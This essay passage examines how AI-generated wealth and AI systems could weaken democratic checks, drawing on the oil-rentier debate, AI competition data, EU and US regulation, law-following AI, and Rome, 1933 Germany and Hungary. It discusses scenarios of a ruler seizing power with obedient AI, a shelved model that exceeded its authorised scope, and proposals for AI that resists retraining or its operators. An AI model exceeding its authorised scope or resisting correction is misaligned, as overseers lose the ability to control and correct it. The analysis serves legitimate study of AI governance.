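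If AI made a country rich within ten years, we should therefore not expect its new wealth to protect its democracy as Denmark's seems to. Most people in the rich democracies these studies covered also worked for a living. If broad prosperity made those democracies stable, a country with an AI economy would need to spread income widely to get the same benefit.

### The dispute over oil

Oil states come closer to the case that worries the pessimists, because their governments can raise money without much work from citizens. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Those that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income. Their governments could keep taxes low, buy support and pay for larger security forces.

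Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that many oil states may have been undemocratic for reasons that predated oil. They followed countries over long periods, some from the nineteenth century, and found that growing reliance on oil did not make a country more authoritarian. In some of their tests it appeared to help democracy. Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 that oil began to hinder democratisation only in the 1970s. Foreign companies had kept much of the profit until governments nationalised the industry, which gave rulers the money.

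Comparisons of a country with itself over time weaken both the claim that oil harms democracy and the claim that wealth protects it. An optimist who uses them to reject the first claim has to accept that they also count against the second. The most defensible conclusion is that oil does more to keep existing dictators in power than to destroy existing democracies. Norway has remained a democracy throughout its oil boom, and Mexico became one while it was a major oil exporter.

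### Whether AI income would work like oil income

The theory that oil frees rulers from depending on their citizens owes much to Beblawi's *The Rentier State in the Arab World* (1987). Rent here means income from owning something scarce rather than from working or taking risks. Beblawi argued that citizens who pay almost no tax demand less say in government. The Arab oil exporters of the 1980s met all four of his conditions for a rentier state.

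| Condition | Arab oil states in the 1980s | A country living on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rent dominates the economy | Oil supplied over 90% of government revenue | Likely if a few companies face little competition |
| The rent comes from abroad | Foreigners bought the oil | True of a country that sells AI services to the world |
| Few people produce it | 2–3% of the workforce | Probably even fewer |
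| The government receives it directly | The state owned the oil | Only if the state owns the AI |

*Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that a state living on taxes from AI would stop caring about its citizens. Goldstein and Salib object by citing Beblawi's second condition, under which rent from inside the country, even a lot of it, does not make a rentier state. They add that if citizens own the AI, the government depends on them to pay the tax. Owners who refused to pay or shut down production would hurt the state much as strikers do today. Goldstein and Salib note that Norway's government needs voters' consent and private companies' help to extract the oil, and that it remains responsive.

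A taxed private industry does differ from a state oilfield. But Beblawi distinguished domestic rent from foreign rent because domestic rent needs a strong productive sector at home, and so a class of people who produce something as well as those who live on rent. AI could provide the productive sector without that class. The rent would be domestic, but most citizens would still contribute nothing that the government needed. For the country with the leading AI companies, much of the income might come from abroad anyway.

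The comparison between owners and strikers also works only for owners who control a company. A person with a few shares cannot order an AI company to withhold its taxes. Goldstein and Salib expect redistribution to spread ownership, because people can buy shares with the money they receive. That could happen while voters still have the power to demand redistribution, but it would not let scattered shareholders stop production together the way workers once could.

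Domestic income can strengthen a ruler in other ways. Malik (2017) argues that research on the Middle East has overstated the role of oil, and that rents also come from foreign aid, money sent home by migrants and governments' manipulation of the economy. A government could create rents from AI by allowing only a few loyal companies to run powerful systems. The companies' profits would then depend on the government's favour, even if it didn't own them.

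Of the arrangements Goldstein and Salib consider, a state that owned the dominant AI would be most like an oil monarchy, and competing companies with many owners would be least like one. If a few private companies paid most of the taxes, the government would still depend on people outside it, but mainly on those who ran the companies.

The Gulf monarchies are also the closest existing example of states that need little from their citizens. Foreigners do most of the work in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, and Bahrain recruits many of its police abroad. When Bahrainis demanded political reform in 2011, the government crushed the protests with the support of forces from neighbouring monarchies. Most Gulf citizens live well materially. According to Beblawi, Kuwait's ruler began sharing the oil money in the 1950s by buying land from prominent families at far above market value. Later governments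 offered free or very cheap schools and hospitals, and a public job for almost any citizen who wanted one.

None of these countries was a liberal democracy before the oil came, so they are not evidence that AI income would destroy one. They do suggest that people can live comfortably for decades under a government that hardly needs them, but their comfort depends on rulers they cannot vote out.

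## Can law, competition and the AI systems themselves restrain those who hold powerful AI?

If citizens could no longer strike or revolt, something else would have to restrain whoever controlled the most powerful AI. Competing developers might do so if none could get far ahead of the rest, as might courts, regulators, or AI systems that refused to help anyone seize power. Events in 2025 and 2026 provided some early tests of each restraint, but mostly against carelessness and commercial pressure rather than someone trying to take over a country.

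### How often the lead changes

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. By June 2026 the lead had changed hands 17 times, according to The Decoder. The median lead lasted about seven weeks, and none after GPT-4's lasted 100 days.

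This is encouraging for anyone who hopes for a balance of power, because a rival that takes first place after seven weeks has matched the leading model within that time. But some of the changes were between models from the same company. OpenAI's o1 replaced its own o1-mini, so OpenAI led for 194 days in a row across the two models. Epoch also counts any rise in the score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error.

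Open-weight models add to the competition. Their developers publish the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it and nobody can take it back. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, according to Epoch AI. In April, for example, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6, three days before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. If this gap holds, someone who monopolised the newest model would face opponents with systems about four months behind.

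The race between countries is less close. Epoch AI found that every model at the top of the index since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months and by as many as 14. Most of the close competition is therefore between American companies, which a single president might be able to command.

### Who has the computers

A rival with equally good software could still lose if it had far fewer chips to run it on. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The data leave out some chips and show who owns the hardware, not who uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent most of what they need. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power the five leading developers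 were using in December 2025, measured in the equivalent of Nvidia's H100 chips.

| Developer | Best estimate, in millions of H100s | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

On these estimates no developer was dominant, since the other four together had about 2.5 times as much computing power as OpenAI. Suppose, very crudely, that the strengths of AI systems can be added together and that each developer can run the same number of copies per chip. OpenAI's systems would then need to be more than 2.5 times as capable as the other developers' to outmatch them combined. If capability doubled every four months, that would take a lead of more than five months over all of them, far longer than the usual seven weeks. If it doubled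 every twelve days, as it would under the tenfold speed-up Davidson thinks possible, a lead of 16 days would be enough.

So competition looks like a real restraint at the present pace of AI progress, but a poor one during an intelligence explosion. The calculation also assumes that the other four would act together, but some might prefer to make a deal with the leader.

The owners of AI hardware are a further check on the developers who rent it, because they could cut off a customer who was plainly attempting something criminal. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading developers probably had access to less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. These developers also sometimes depend on one another. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, rents computing power to both Anthropic and Google. But the concentration of computing power also makes it easier for a government to take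 control of AI for itself, because it would need the cooperation of only a handful of companies.

### Models that outsiders cannot use

Rankings of this kind cannot include a model that its developer withholds. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, its partners in Project Glasswing were already using the model to find and fix bugs. In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than three and a half times the highest monthly figure before Mythos, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the model caused much of the increase.

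That same month GPT-5.5 Pro was still first in Epoch's ranking, and Epoch's table listed an early version of Mythos Preview without a score. The seven-week figure therefore covers only public models, and the gap between the best private model and what everyone else can use may be wider. The partners used their head start to repair software. Someone with the same head start could have used it to break into the network of a rival or a government.

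Even when a developer is right to hold a model back, doing so leaves the balance of power weakest for the most dangerous capabilities, and the public has to rely on the developer's good intentions or on the law.

### The European AI Act

Among liberal democracies, the European Union has probably given officials the most legal power over AI developers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from companies that make general-purpose models, test those models, and order the companies to reduce the risks they pose. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026).

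According to the European Commission's guidance, companies must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and must assess and reduce the serious risks it creates. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that these risks include loss of control over the model. The notification requirement gives a regulator some chance of learning about a powerful system early, which a government would need to do to step in before a laboratory became too strong.

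The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within weeks. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* to 24 August. Some concerned security, outside evaluation and how models are monitored after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

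*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by November the Commission had gone back to OpenAI and Anthropic with questions about their recent safety incidents. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

In Europe, a small office has to check the work of very large companies. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. In the autumn, Pour Demain, other groups and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders. They complained that the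 strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked for officials who could verify claims about computing power and test results.

The Commission's leverage also depends on companies wanting to sell in Europe. The strongest developers are American, and *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) describes how the Trump administration has pressed Brussels over its digital rules. The Act could help expose a dangerous laboratory, but it does not cover AI that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not stop a European government from building an army of AI systems loyal to its leader.

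### American laws and promises

The United States has no comparable federal law. Several states have written their own laws, and the White House accord of September 2026 adds voluntary promises.

| Measure | What it asks of developers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety plan and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Binding from January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Submit to independent audits | Binding from 2028 |
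| California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025 | Optional certification by private bodies that the state licenses, in return for some protection in lawsuits | A bill when introduced |
| White House accord | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee | None |

New York's penalties are small compared with Europe's. A first violation can cost a developer up to $1 million, which is less than an hour's revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year. The reporting duty may matter more than the fine, because officials, journalists and investors can act on what a company discloses. State AI laws are also under political threat, since in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court.

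The accord covers more of a developer's work than the state laws do, but nobody can enforce it. Trump calls it "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It asks companies to monitor their models during training and use, and to make sure the models do not hack into other systems. But it names no common auditor and sets no standard method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks similarly paid credit-rating agencies to rate the banks' own products, and many of the ratings turned out to be far too generous.

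The board committee may be weaker still in a company that one person controls. Mark Zuckerberg, who signed for Meta, holds most of its shareholder votes and can replace directors who displease him. ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord* reported that Trump told reporters he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", although the accord leaves room for later legislation.

Voters may push for that legislation. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because of concerns about AI and data centres, according to voter surveys that the Financial Times cited and Uuk summarised. This is evidence that elections still respond to concerns about AI, while citizens still have most of their economic leverage. A law may not follow soon, since the president can veto a bill and Congress needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him.

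All four American measures apply to companies. None limits what a president may do with AI, and the president is best placed to carry out a self-coup.

### The president and the executive branch

American lawyers have argued for decades over the unitary executive theory, which holds that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to direct every official. In practice, no president can direct them all, because the federal government has roughly two million civilian employees. If each made only ten decisions a day, the president would have 20 million to review. Officials therefore keep a good deal of discretion, whatever the courts decide about the theory.

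Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), an essay for Lawfare, that AI could remove this practical limit. Systems that had learned a president's preferences could check or make decisions across the whole government. He also expects AI to increase presidential power in other ways, for example by making it possible to enforce laws far more completely than Congress imagined when it passed them. A president could then choose which laws to enforce fully, and against whom.

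A change like this would preserve legal continuity. A court that had already accepted the president's right to direct every official could hardly object once that control became effective. But citizens would lose the protection that reluctant officials give them.

AI systems that carry out a president's orders would be good for democracy in some ways. Voters elect the president and not the civil service, so an official who obstructs a lawful policy is overriding their choice. But the same systems would also work for unlawful orders. Congress could try to separate lawful orders from unlawful ones by requiring agencies to record every instruction to an AI system and letting independent inspectors read the records. It would have to pass such a law over the objections of the president whose instructions the records would expose.

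A company that supplies the government can also refuse to help. Early in 2026 the Department of Defense wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for any lawful purpose, but the company would not drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department labelled the company a risk to the military supply chain. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related order issued under a different law.

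The dispute shows that a developer can refuse a government's demands and that courts will hear its case. But the department did not have to wait for the courts, because OpenAI reached an agreement with it within hours of Trump's order. OpenAI said its agreement kept similar limits. Still, competition between developers, which stops any one of them from becoming too powerful, also makes it easier for a government to replace a supplier that objects. The government also has a democratic argument, since nobody elected Anthropic to decide what the military may do. That argument is strongest if Congress sets the limits, but Congress has set few on the use of AI for surveillance and weapons.

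### AI systems that refuse unlawful orders

If laws and rival companies cannot stop a ruler in time, the AI systems might. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and three fellow legal scholars propose that developers build AI agents to refuse to break a broad range of laws, even when their users order them to. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that are completely loyal and do not fear prison. Under their proposal, the law would place duties directly on AI agents without giving them rights, unlike the scheme that Goldstein and Salib prefer. O'Keefe and his colleagues consider law-following most urgent for agents that do the government's work, whose refusals could replace the reluctance of soldiers and officials.

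The proposal is attractive for a liberal democracy because legislatures have already chosen the values, so the developer would not have to. But people often disagree about whether an order is lawful, and a president can usually find a lawyer who will say it is. A system that accepted the opinion of the president's lawyers would offer little protection, while one that waited for a court might be useless in an emergency.

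A ruler who can change the law can get around law-following AI even more easily. In Germany, such systems might well have refused to beat up opposition politicians in February 1933, but by April, after parliament had passed the Enabling Act, they would have carried out whatever the cabinet decreed. Law-following AI is therefore likely to protect legal continuity better than functional continuity.

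Anthropic has tried to cover such cases in its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, which describes the character and values the company wants its model to have. Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have always needed, and to refuse to help, even if the request comes from Anthropic. It also asks Claude to consider whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, whether elections, courts or a free press can still hold that person to account, and whether they are acting openly. The Enabling Act would fail those tests because the government had arrested many of the deputies who would have voted against it.

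This goes further than obeying the law and relies much more on the model's judgement. Reasonable people disagree about whether a court-packing plan or an emergency decree is legitimate, and a system used by millions of people would apply one company's answer everywhere. The text also covers only Anthropic's general models, and the company has some specialised models that do not fully fit it.

In the document, Anthropic also asks Claude not to resist correction or retraining by the company's legitimate processes, because nobody can yet be sure that the model's values came out as intended. This creates a deeper difficulty, since someone who captured those processes could try to train the refusals away. Making the model resist all retraining would prevent this, but then nobody could correct the AI's mistakes, which is the problem with Dickens's second exception.

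### AI that serves no operator

A more radical proposal is to stop trying to build AGI that does what its operators want. Like Dickens, the proposal's supporters worry about the power that an obedient AGI gives its operators. They add that this danger lasts as long as the system exists, because its operators can change their minds or be replaced by worse ones. The danger from a misaligned system, by contrast, is greatest during the transition, before anyone has learned to build a safe one. If there were a 2% chance each year that somebody used an obedient AGI to take power, the chance of it happening within fifty years would be about 64%.

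Allowing only elected leaders to use AGI would not remove the danger. If a leader ignored the restrictions on its use, an obedient AGI would not resist, much like a police force that put the leader's wishes ahead of the rules. Other people might be too weak to enforce the restrictions.

Supporters of this idea want liberal democracies to develop AGI over generations as a shared social institution. The systems would help people and respect their rights, but be independent enough to resist anyone who tried to take them over. The models for this include constitutional courts and universities, where academic freedom and the habit of open criticism help scholars resist powerful people who want a particular answer. The systems could be publicly or privately owned, as electricity utilities are, if the owners accepted close public supervision.

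The proposal takes the problem of obedience more seriously than most work on AI safety does. But a university cannot put down a revolt and a court depends on other people to enforce its judgments, whereas an independent AGI might not need anyone's help. If it developed aims that people disliked, they might have no way to stop it. Even supporters say nobody can predict what preferences such systems would acquire. They also say that dictatorships would have no use for an AGI with democratic rules built in, and would then have more reason to build obedient systems of their own.

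### Whether a model's character could be enough

OpenAI's decision in September to shelve a model that did not reliably keep to its authorised scope suggests that developers cannot yet promise to deliver any of these designs. A company that cannot keep a model to its task cannot guarantee that the model would refuse to join a coup while obeying every proper order. But the decision also suggests that developers can restrain themselves, since OpenAI found the fault in its own testing and gave up a planned release because of it, even with competitors close behind.

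Better training might fix the fault without settling who should be in charge. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, argues that no one entity, including the AI itself, should have a monopoly on intelligence. He gives this as his personal view in *All Watched Over*, a July 2026 post on Windows on Theory. He supports training guardrails into models, but thinks that a model's personality "is never a substitute for our democratic process". He writes that the United States has lasted 250 years because other institutions could check its presidents, not because they were all saints or geniuses.

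Barak is answering people who think AI is so dangerous that only the government, a careful laboratory or a well-behaved AI should control it. He accepts that the dangers are real. But some of the Soviet spies of the McCarthy period were real too, and he thinks Americans later saw that the hunt for them had not been worth the loss of freedom. He also doubts that a society can reach a decentralised future by centralised means, since violent revolutions often end in authoritarian governments.

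His comparison with the presidency is persuasive, but the checks on presidents have always relied on human officials and soldiers. If AI systems took their place, whether a court ruling had any effect would depend on the systems' character. Checks and balances would still be necessary, but they might not work unless the systems were disposed to respect them.

Lazar and Pascal (2024) argue in *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?* that people may also fail to use the controls they have. Decades of research on automation suggest that humans are bad at supervising a machine that nearly always gets things right, because they stop paying attention. If AGI governed better than people did, officials would be tempted to let it carry out their decisions, then make them, and finally choose the priorities, all without anyone having to seize power. Lazar and Pascal want democratic institutions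 run by people to exercise control, and do not think that having some AI systems watch others would solve the problem. They also suggest a publicly funded AI developer alongside the private ones.

Democracies already divide control over some dangerous decisions, and they could do the same with the AI systems that governments use. A president might give the systems orders, but changing what they refuse to do would require the consent of the legislature and a court. Inspectors from more than one party could test the systems. Retraining the police's systems for a coup would then require help from people who do not answer to the president. Urgent repairs would take longer, and the arrangement would fail if one party controlled all three branches and wanted it to fail. It would also do nothing about a more capable system that a company or an agency had kept secret.

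## Historical cases in which the forms were kept and power moved

Courts and legislatures can restrain a ruler only if judges and legislators are willing to try and if other people carry out their decisions. In Rome under Augustus, Germany in 1933 and Hungary after 2010, most of the old offices remained while citizens lost some or all of their power to remove the ruler. This required many people to cooperate, and some of them could have refused.

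### Rome: soldiers who depended on their generals

Roman citizens elected consuls every year to govern the state and command its armies. Soldiers served the state in principle, but the state gave them no pension, and by the first century BC many hoped to be given a farm when they left the army. The historian P. A. Brunt argued in *The Army and the Land in the Roman Revolution* (1962) that this hope tied soldiers to their generals, because the senate was reluctant to provide land.

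Pompey's soldiers had reason to conclude that a powerful general would do more for them than the senate would. Pompey came home from a victorious war in the east in 62 BC, disbanded his army and asked the senate for land for his men. The senate stalled for about two years. Pompey then allied himself with Julius Caesar, who as consul in 59 BC forced a land law through the assembly with the help of Pompey's veterans.

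Soldiers had already decided a crisis in 88 BC, when an assembly took the command of another eastern war from Sulla and gave it to his rival Marius. Sulla asked his army to march on Rome. According to the ancient historian Appian, all but one of his senior officers left him, but the soldiers followed because they expected plunder in the east and feared that Marius would take other troops. In 40 BC the armies of Mark Antony and of Octavian, Caesar's heir, met at Brundisium and refused to fight each other, so their commanders had to make terms.

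Historians disagree about how early this dependence became dangerous. Erich Gruen argued in *The Last Generation of the Roman Republic* (1974) that the institutions worked fairly well until Caesar's civil war destroyed them. But once the civil wars began, soldiers had to rely on their commanders for rewards. Octavian won the last of these wars in 31 BC. In his account of his career, he says he settled more than 300,000 soldiers in colonies or sent them home, and paid about 860 million sesterces for land.

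In January 27 BC, Octavian formally returned the state to the senate and people. The senate gave him the name Augustus and a ten-year command over a group of provinces, including Spain, Gaul and Syria, that held most of the legions. He also continued to be elected consul every year. In 23 BC he gave up the consulship, which let other nobles compete for it again, and received the powers of a tribune for life. He could propose laws, summon the senate and veto the acts of other officials. He also received military authority greater than that of any other governor. Most of these powers had some precedent in the Republic, but nobody had held so many together for so long.

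Elections continued under Augustus, but candidates he recommended could expect to win. Liberties' *Republic on the Brink* (2026), an essay comparing Rome with the United States, describes how he kept senators feeling useful with regular meetings and honours while administration moved elsewhere. In AD 14 his successor, Tiberius, transferred the election of magistrates from the assemblies to the senate. The historian Tacitus reports that the people only grumbled. By then, they had been unable to vote out the man in charge for at least forty years. Private citizens continued to become consuls until AD 541.

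Property owners had good reasons to accept the arrangement. Augustus had ended a long period of civil war and land seizures, and magistrates still heard lawsuits over debts and inheritances. Roman private law was most highly developed under the emperors.

An army of AI systems would not need farms as Roman soldiers did, and it would not refuse to fight, as they did at Brundisium, unless somebody had designed it to. It would still need power, spare parts and software updates, and whoever controlled these could gain the kind of hold that Roman generals had over their men. A legislature could avoid the senate's mistake by dividing control of these supplies among several public bodies.

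The comparison also fails in other ways. The Republic was never a liberal democracy, since voters had to come to Rome in person, the votes of the rich counted for more in electing consuls, and a large part of the population lived in slavery. Emperors also still depended on human soldiers, who killed several of them. Members of Caligula's guard murdered him in AD 41. The senate then discussed restoring the Republic, but the guards chose another emperor, which shows that soldiers who can refuse a ruler do not necessarily use that power for anyone else's benefit.

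### Germany: how parliament gave up its power

Article 48 of Germany's 1919 constitution let the president use troops and suspend certain basic rights to restore public order. The Reichstag, Germany's parliament, could cancel his measures, but he could dissolve it. From 1930 no chancellor had a dependable majority, so governments relied on presidential decrees. In 1932 the Reichstag passed five laws while the president issued about sixty decrees. Germany had therefore largely stopped governing through parliament before President Hindenburg appointed Adolf Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933.

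On 27 February 1933 an arsonist set fire to the Reichstag. The next day Hindenburg signed a decree under Article 48 that suspended freedom of speech, the press and assembly. It let the police hold people without trial and the national government take over state governments. Police arrested thousands of Communists, whom the government blamed for the fire. Even so, the Nazis won only 44% of the vote on 5 March and needed their nationalist allies for a majority.

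The Enabling Act, which came to a vote on 23 March, allowed the cabinet to make laws by itself, including laws that departed from the constitution. For it to pass, two thirds of the deputies had to attend, and two thirds of those present had to vote yes. Storm troopers, the Nazi party's private army, stood in and around the hall. All 81 Communists and 26 of the Social Democrats were missing, most because they were in prison, in hiding or abroad. The Act passed by 444 votes to 94, with only the Social Democrats voting against it.

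The 72 Catholic Centre Party deputies who voted yes are often blamed for the result. The vote count shows how much they could have changed it on their own.

| Share of votes for the Act | Centre votes yes | Centre votes no |
|---|---|---|
| **The missing Communists and Social Democrats stay away** | 83% (the actual result) | 69% |
| **They attend and vote no** | 69% | 58% |

Either the arrests or the Centre's votes would have been enough for the government, and it had both. A walkout by the Centre and the Social Democrats would have left 372 deputies, short of the 432 that the constitution required. But the Reichstag had just changed its rules to count deputies who stayed away without permission as present. Hermann Göring, who presided, also left the Communists out when calculating how many deputies had to attend. The historian Richard Evans, in *The Coming of the Third Reich* (2003), says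 that this had no basis in law.

The Enabling Act was supposed to expire after four years and to leave the Reichstag, the states' chamber and the president's powers alone. The government abolished the states' chamber in 1934. Hindenburg died that August, and Hitler took over the president's powers and had soldiers swear an oath to him personally. A Reichstag chosen from a single Nazi list renewed the Act in 1937. Nobody formally repealed the constitution of 1919.

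### Why German officials obeyed

Thirteen years earlier, German officials had refused to serve an illegal government. In March 1920 rebel troops seized Berlin and declared the politician Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Many civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank refused him money, and a general strike helped end the coup within days.

In 1933 the orders came from a chancellor whom the president had lawfully appointed, which gave officials who might otherwise have refused a reason, or an excuse, to obey. A general strike was also much less promising because about six million people were out of work. The contrast supports the view that citizens lose leverage when employers don't need them, although fear and divisions between Social Democrats and Communists also discouraged resistance.

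AI could make it easier for a ruler in Hitler's position to arrest opponents. Hitler's government depended on police to find opponents and on clerks to process the arrests. An AI system could identify likely organisers from their messages and do the clerks' work without delaying arrests or warning anyone.

Only 52 days passed between Hitler's appointment as chancellor in 1933 and the Enabling Act. That speed is relevant to established democracies, but Germany is otherwise a poor guide to them. Its republic was only fourteen years old, many judges, generals and landowners had never wanted it, and Hitler's storm troopers numbered several hundred thousand.

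### Fraenkel's dual state

Ernst Fraenkel, a Jewish labour lawyer who practised in Berlin until he fled in 1938, argued in *The Dual State* (1941) that Nazi Germany contained two systems of rule. In the "normative state", courts and agencies applied statutes much as before. In the "prerogative state", the political police and the party could act against anyone without legal limits. Fraenkel regarded the decree issued after the Reichstag fire as the regime's real constitution, because it put political action beyond the reach of ordinary law.

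Ordinary law survived largely because a private economy needed it. A manufacturer could not plan production without knowing that suppliers would deliver and customers would pay, so courts kept enforcing contracts, protecting patents and settling disputes between firms. This also suited the government, which needed those firms for rearmament.

The prerogative state decided which cases were political, however, so nobody could rely on the courts once officials took an interest in a case. Fraenkel describes a Berlin court that accepted the use of the fire decree against a Catholic youth group. The decree was meant to prevent Communist violence, and the court reasoned that religious division might help the Communists. Contract law was unreliable too. In 1936 Germany's highest civil court let the film company Ufa cancel its contract with Erik Charell, a Jewish director. The contract allowed Ufa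 to withdraw if illness, death or something similar prevented him from working, and the court held that his being Jewish was a comparable reason.

Fraenkel's account is a reason not to judge a country's freedom by whether its firms can still sue each other. A government with powerful AI could offer excellent commercial courts with quick, cheap judgments and still be free to destroy anyone it chose.

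AI could also change the balance between the two systems. The Nazi government did not have enough officials to judge the politics of every lease and loan, even if it had wanted to. AI systems could do that. The economic reason for keeping ordinary law might weaken too. If a few AI companies produced most of a country's output, the government would need to reassure those companies but would have much less need to reassure shopkeepers, tenants and workers.

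### Hungary: lawful change by a supermajority

Hungary's democracy declined slowly and without mass violence. BTI (2026), a survey of political and economic change, explains that by 2010 the financial crisis and a scandal over a speech by the prime minister had discredited the governing parties. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won more than two thirds of the seats in parliament. Hungary's parliament has one chamber, and a two-thirds majority can amend the constitution, so Fidesz needed no other party's consent. It wrote a new constitution, which took effect in 2012, and a new electoral law.

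*How Viktor Orbán Loses* (Scheppele, 2026) describes how Hungary's electoral law favored Fidesz. Some rural districts, where Fidesz was strong, had as few as 30,000 voters, while some city districts had 90,000. A rural vote could therefore count three times as much as a city vote. The law also gave extra seats to the largest party, so Fidesz could win a two-thirds majority with less than half the vote.

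| Election | Winner | Share of party-list votes | Share of seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Fidesz | 53% | 68% |
| 2014 | Fidesz | 45% | 67% |
| 2018 | Fidesz | 49% | 67% |
| 2022 | Fidesz | 54% | 68% |
| 2026 | Tisza | 54% | 71% |

Orbán also protected his position against a future defeat. *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?* (Scheppele, 2026) describes how he gave loyal officials terms of six, nine or twelve years. A three-member Fiscal Council could veto the national budget, and the president could dissolve parliament if it had no budget by 31 March. Two appointees on the council could therefore help bring down an elected government by blocking its budget.

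All this required cooperation. Fidesz deputies had to vote for the laws. Almost all village mayors were loyal to the party, and Scheppele says some of them bought votes or threatened to withhold state benefits. The chief prosecutor left Orbán's circle alone, and allied businessmen bought much of the press. Businesses kept trading within the European Union's market, though well-connected people did especially well from public contracts.

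### The election of April 2026

Péter Magyar, who had belonged to Fidesz for about twenty years, understood the system and campaigned mainly in the countryside, where he sometimes held six or eight rallies a day. His new party, Tisza, won the election on 12 April with a record turnout of almost 80%. Orbán conceded the same night, according to *Elections in Hungary* (2026), an analysis by the Polish research institute OSW. *The Limits of Electoral Autocracy* (Végh, 2026) points out that Fidesz lost under rules it had designed to keep itself in power. Those rules also gave Magyar a supermajority that he would not have won under a proportional system.

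Several institutions outside Orbán's control had refused to cooperate with him. The European Union was withholding about €18 billion, and the European Parliament would not lift Magyar's immunity from prosecution. After the vote, state officials changed sides. Some wrote to Magyar's team to pledge loyalty, and others leaked copies of documents that their superiors had ordered them to shred.

AI could make this kind of reversal harder. An automated office would destroy the documents without keeping a copy, unless its designers required one. Orbán also had a special police force headed by his former bodyguard, and Scheppele thought the force could cause serious trouble if it remained loyal to him. Magyar dismissed the head within weeks. If the force had consisted of AI systems that only Orbán could command, dismissing its head might not have ended Orbán's control of it.

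The technology also helped the opposition. During the campaign, an anonymous website seemed to threaten to release a sex tape of Magyar, and his supporters flooded the internet with AI-generated pictures of Orbán in bed with other leaders. The pictures would have made it harder for voters to tell a real tape from a fake, and no tape appeared. Rulers can use the same method to discredit real evidence against themselves, so it does not reliably favor democrats.

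### Whether Hungary has recovered

Magyar's government ended the state of emergency that had let Orbán rule by decree since 2020, then used its supermajority against the rest of his system. OSW's *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026) notes that a June amendment limited prime ministers to eight years in office, including past service, which in practice bars Orbán from returning. In July parliament passed an amendment removing President Tamás Sulyok, an Orbán appointee, by 139 votes to 6, according to CNA's *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president* (2026). Scheppele had expected Sulyok to obstruct such changes, but he reluctantly signed the amendment and left office on 20 July.

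The same amendment set a retirement age of 70 for constitutional judges, which would remove four of the fifteen, including the court's president. It also limited deputies to twelve years in parliament, so several leading Fidesz politicians could not stand again. Lidovky.cz's *Fidesz přepnul prezidenta na ruční ovládání, tvrdí premiér Magyar* reports that Human Rights Watch compared the changes to measures from the Fidesz era. András Baka, a former chief justice whom Fidesz had removed in 2011, replied that a state under the rule of law could not use such methods, but that Orbán had captured the Hungarian state. In August parliament elected Baka president.

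Baka's defence is reasonable for officials whose job was to protect a defeated government. It is much weaker for rules that keep opponents off the ballot, since voters had just shown they could reject those opponents themselves. Sadurski (2026), in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*, warns that Magyar is using Fidesz's own methods against it and leaves open whether this will be good for democracy.

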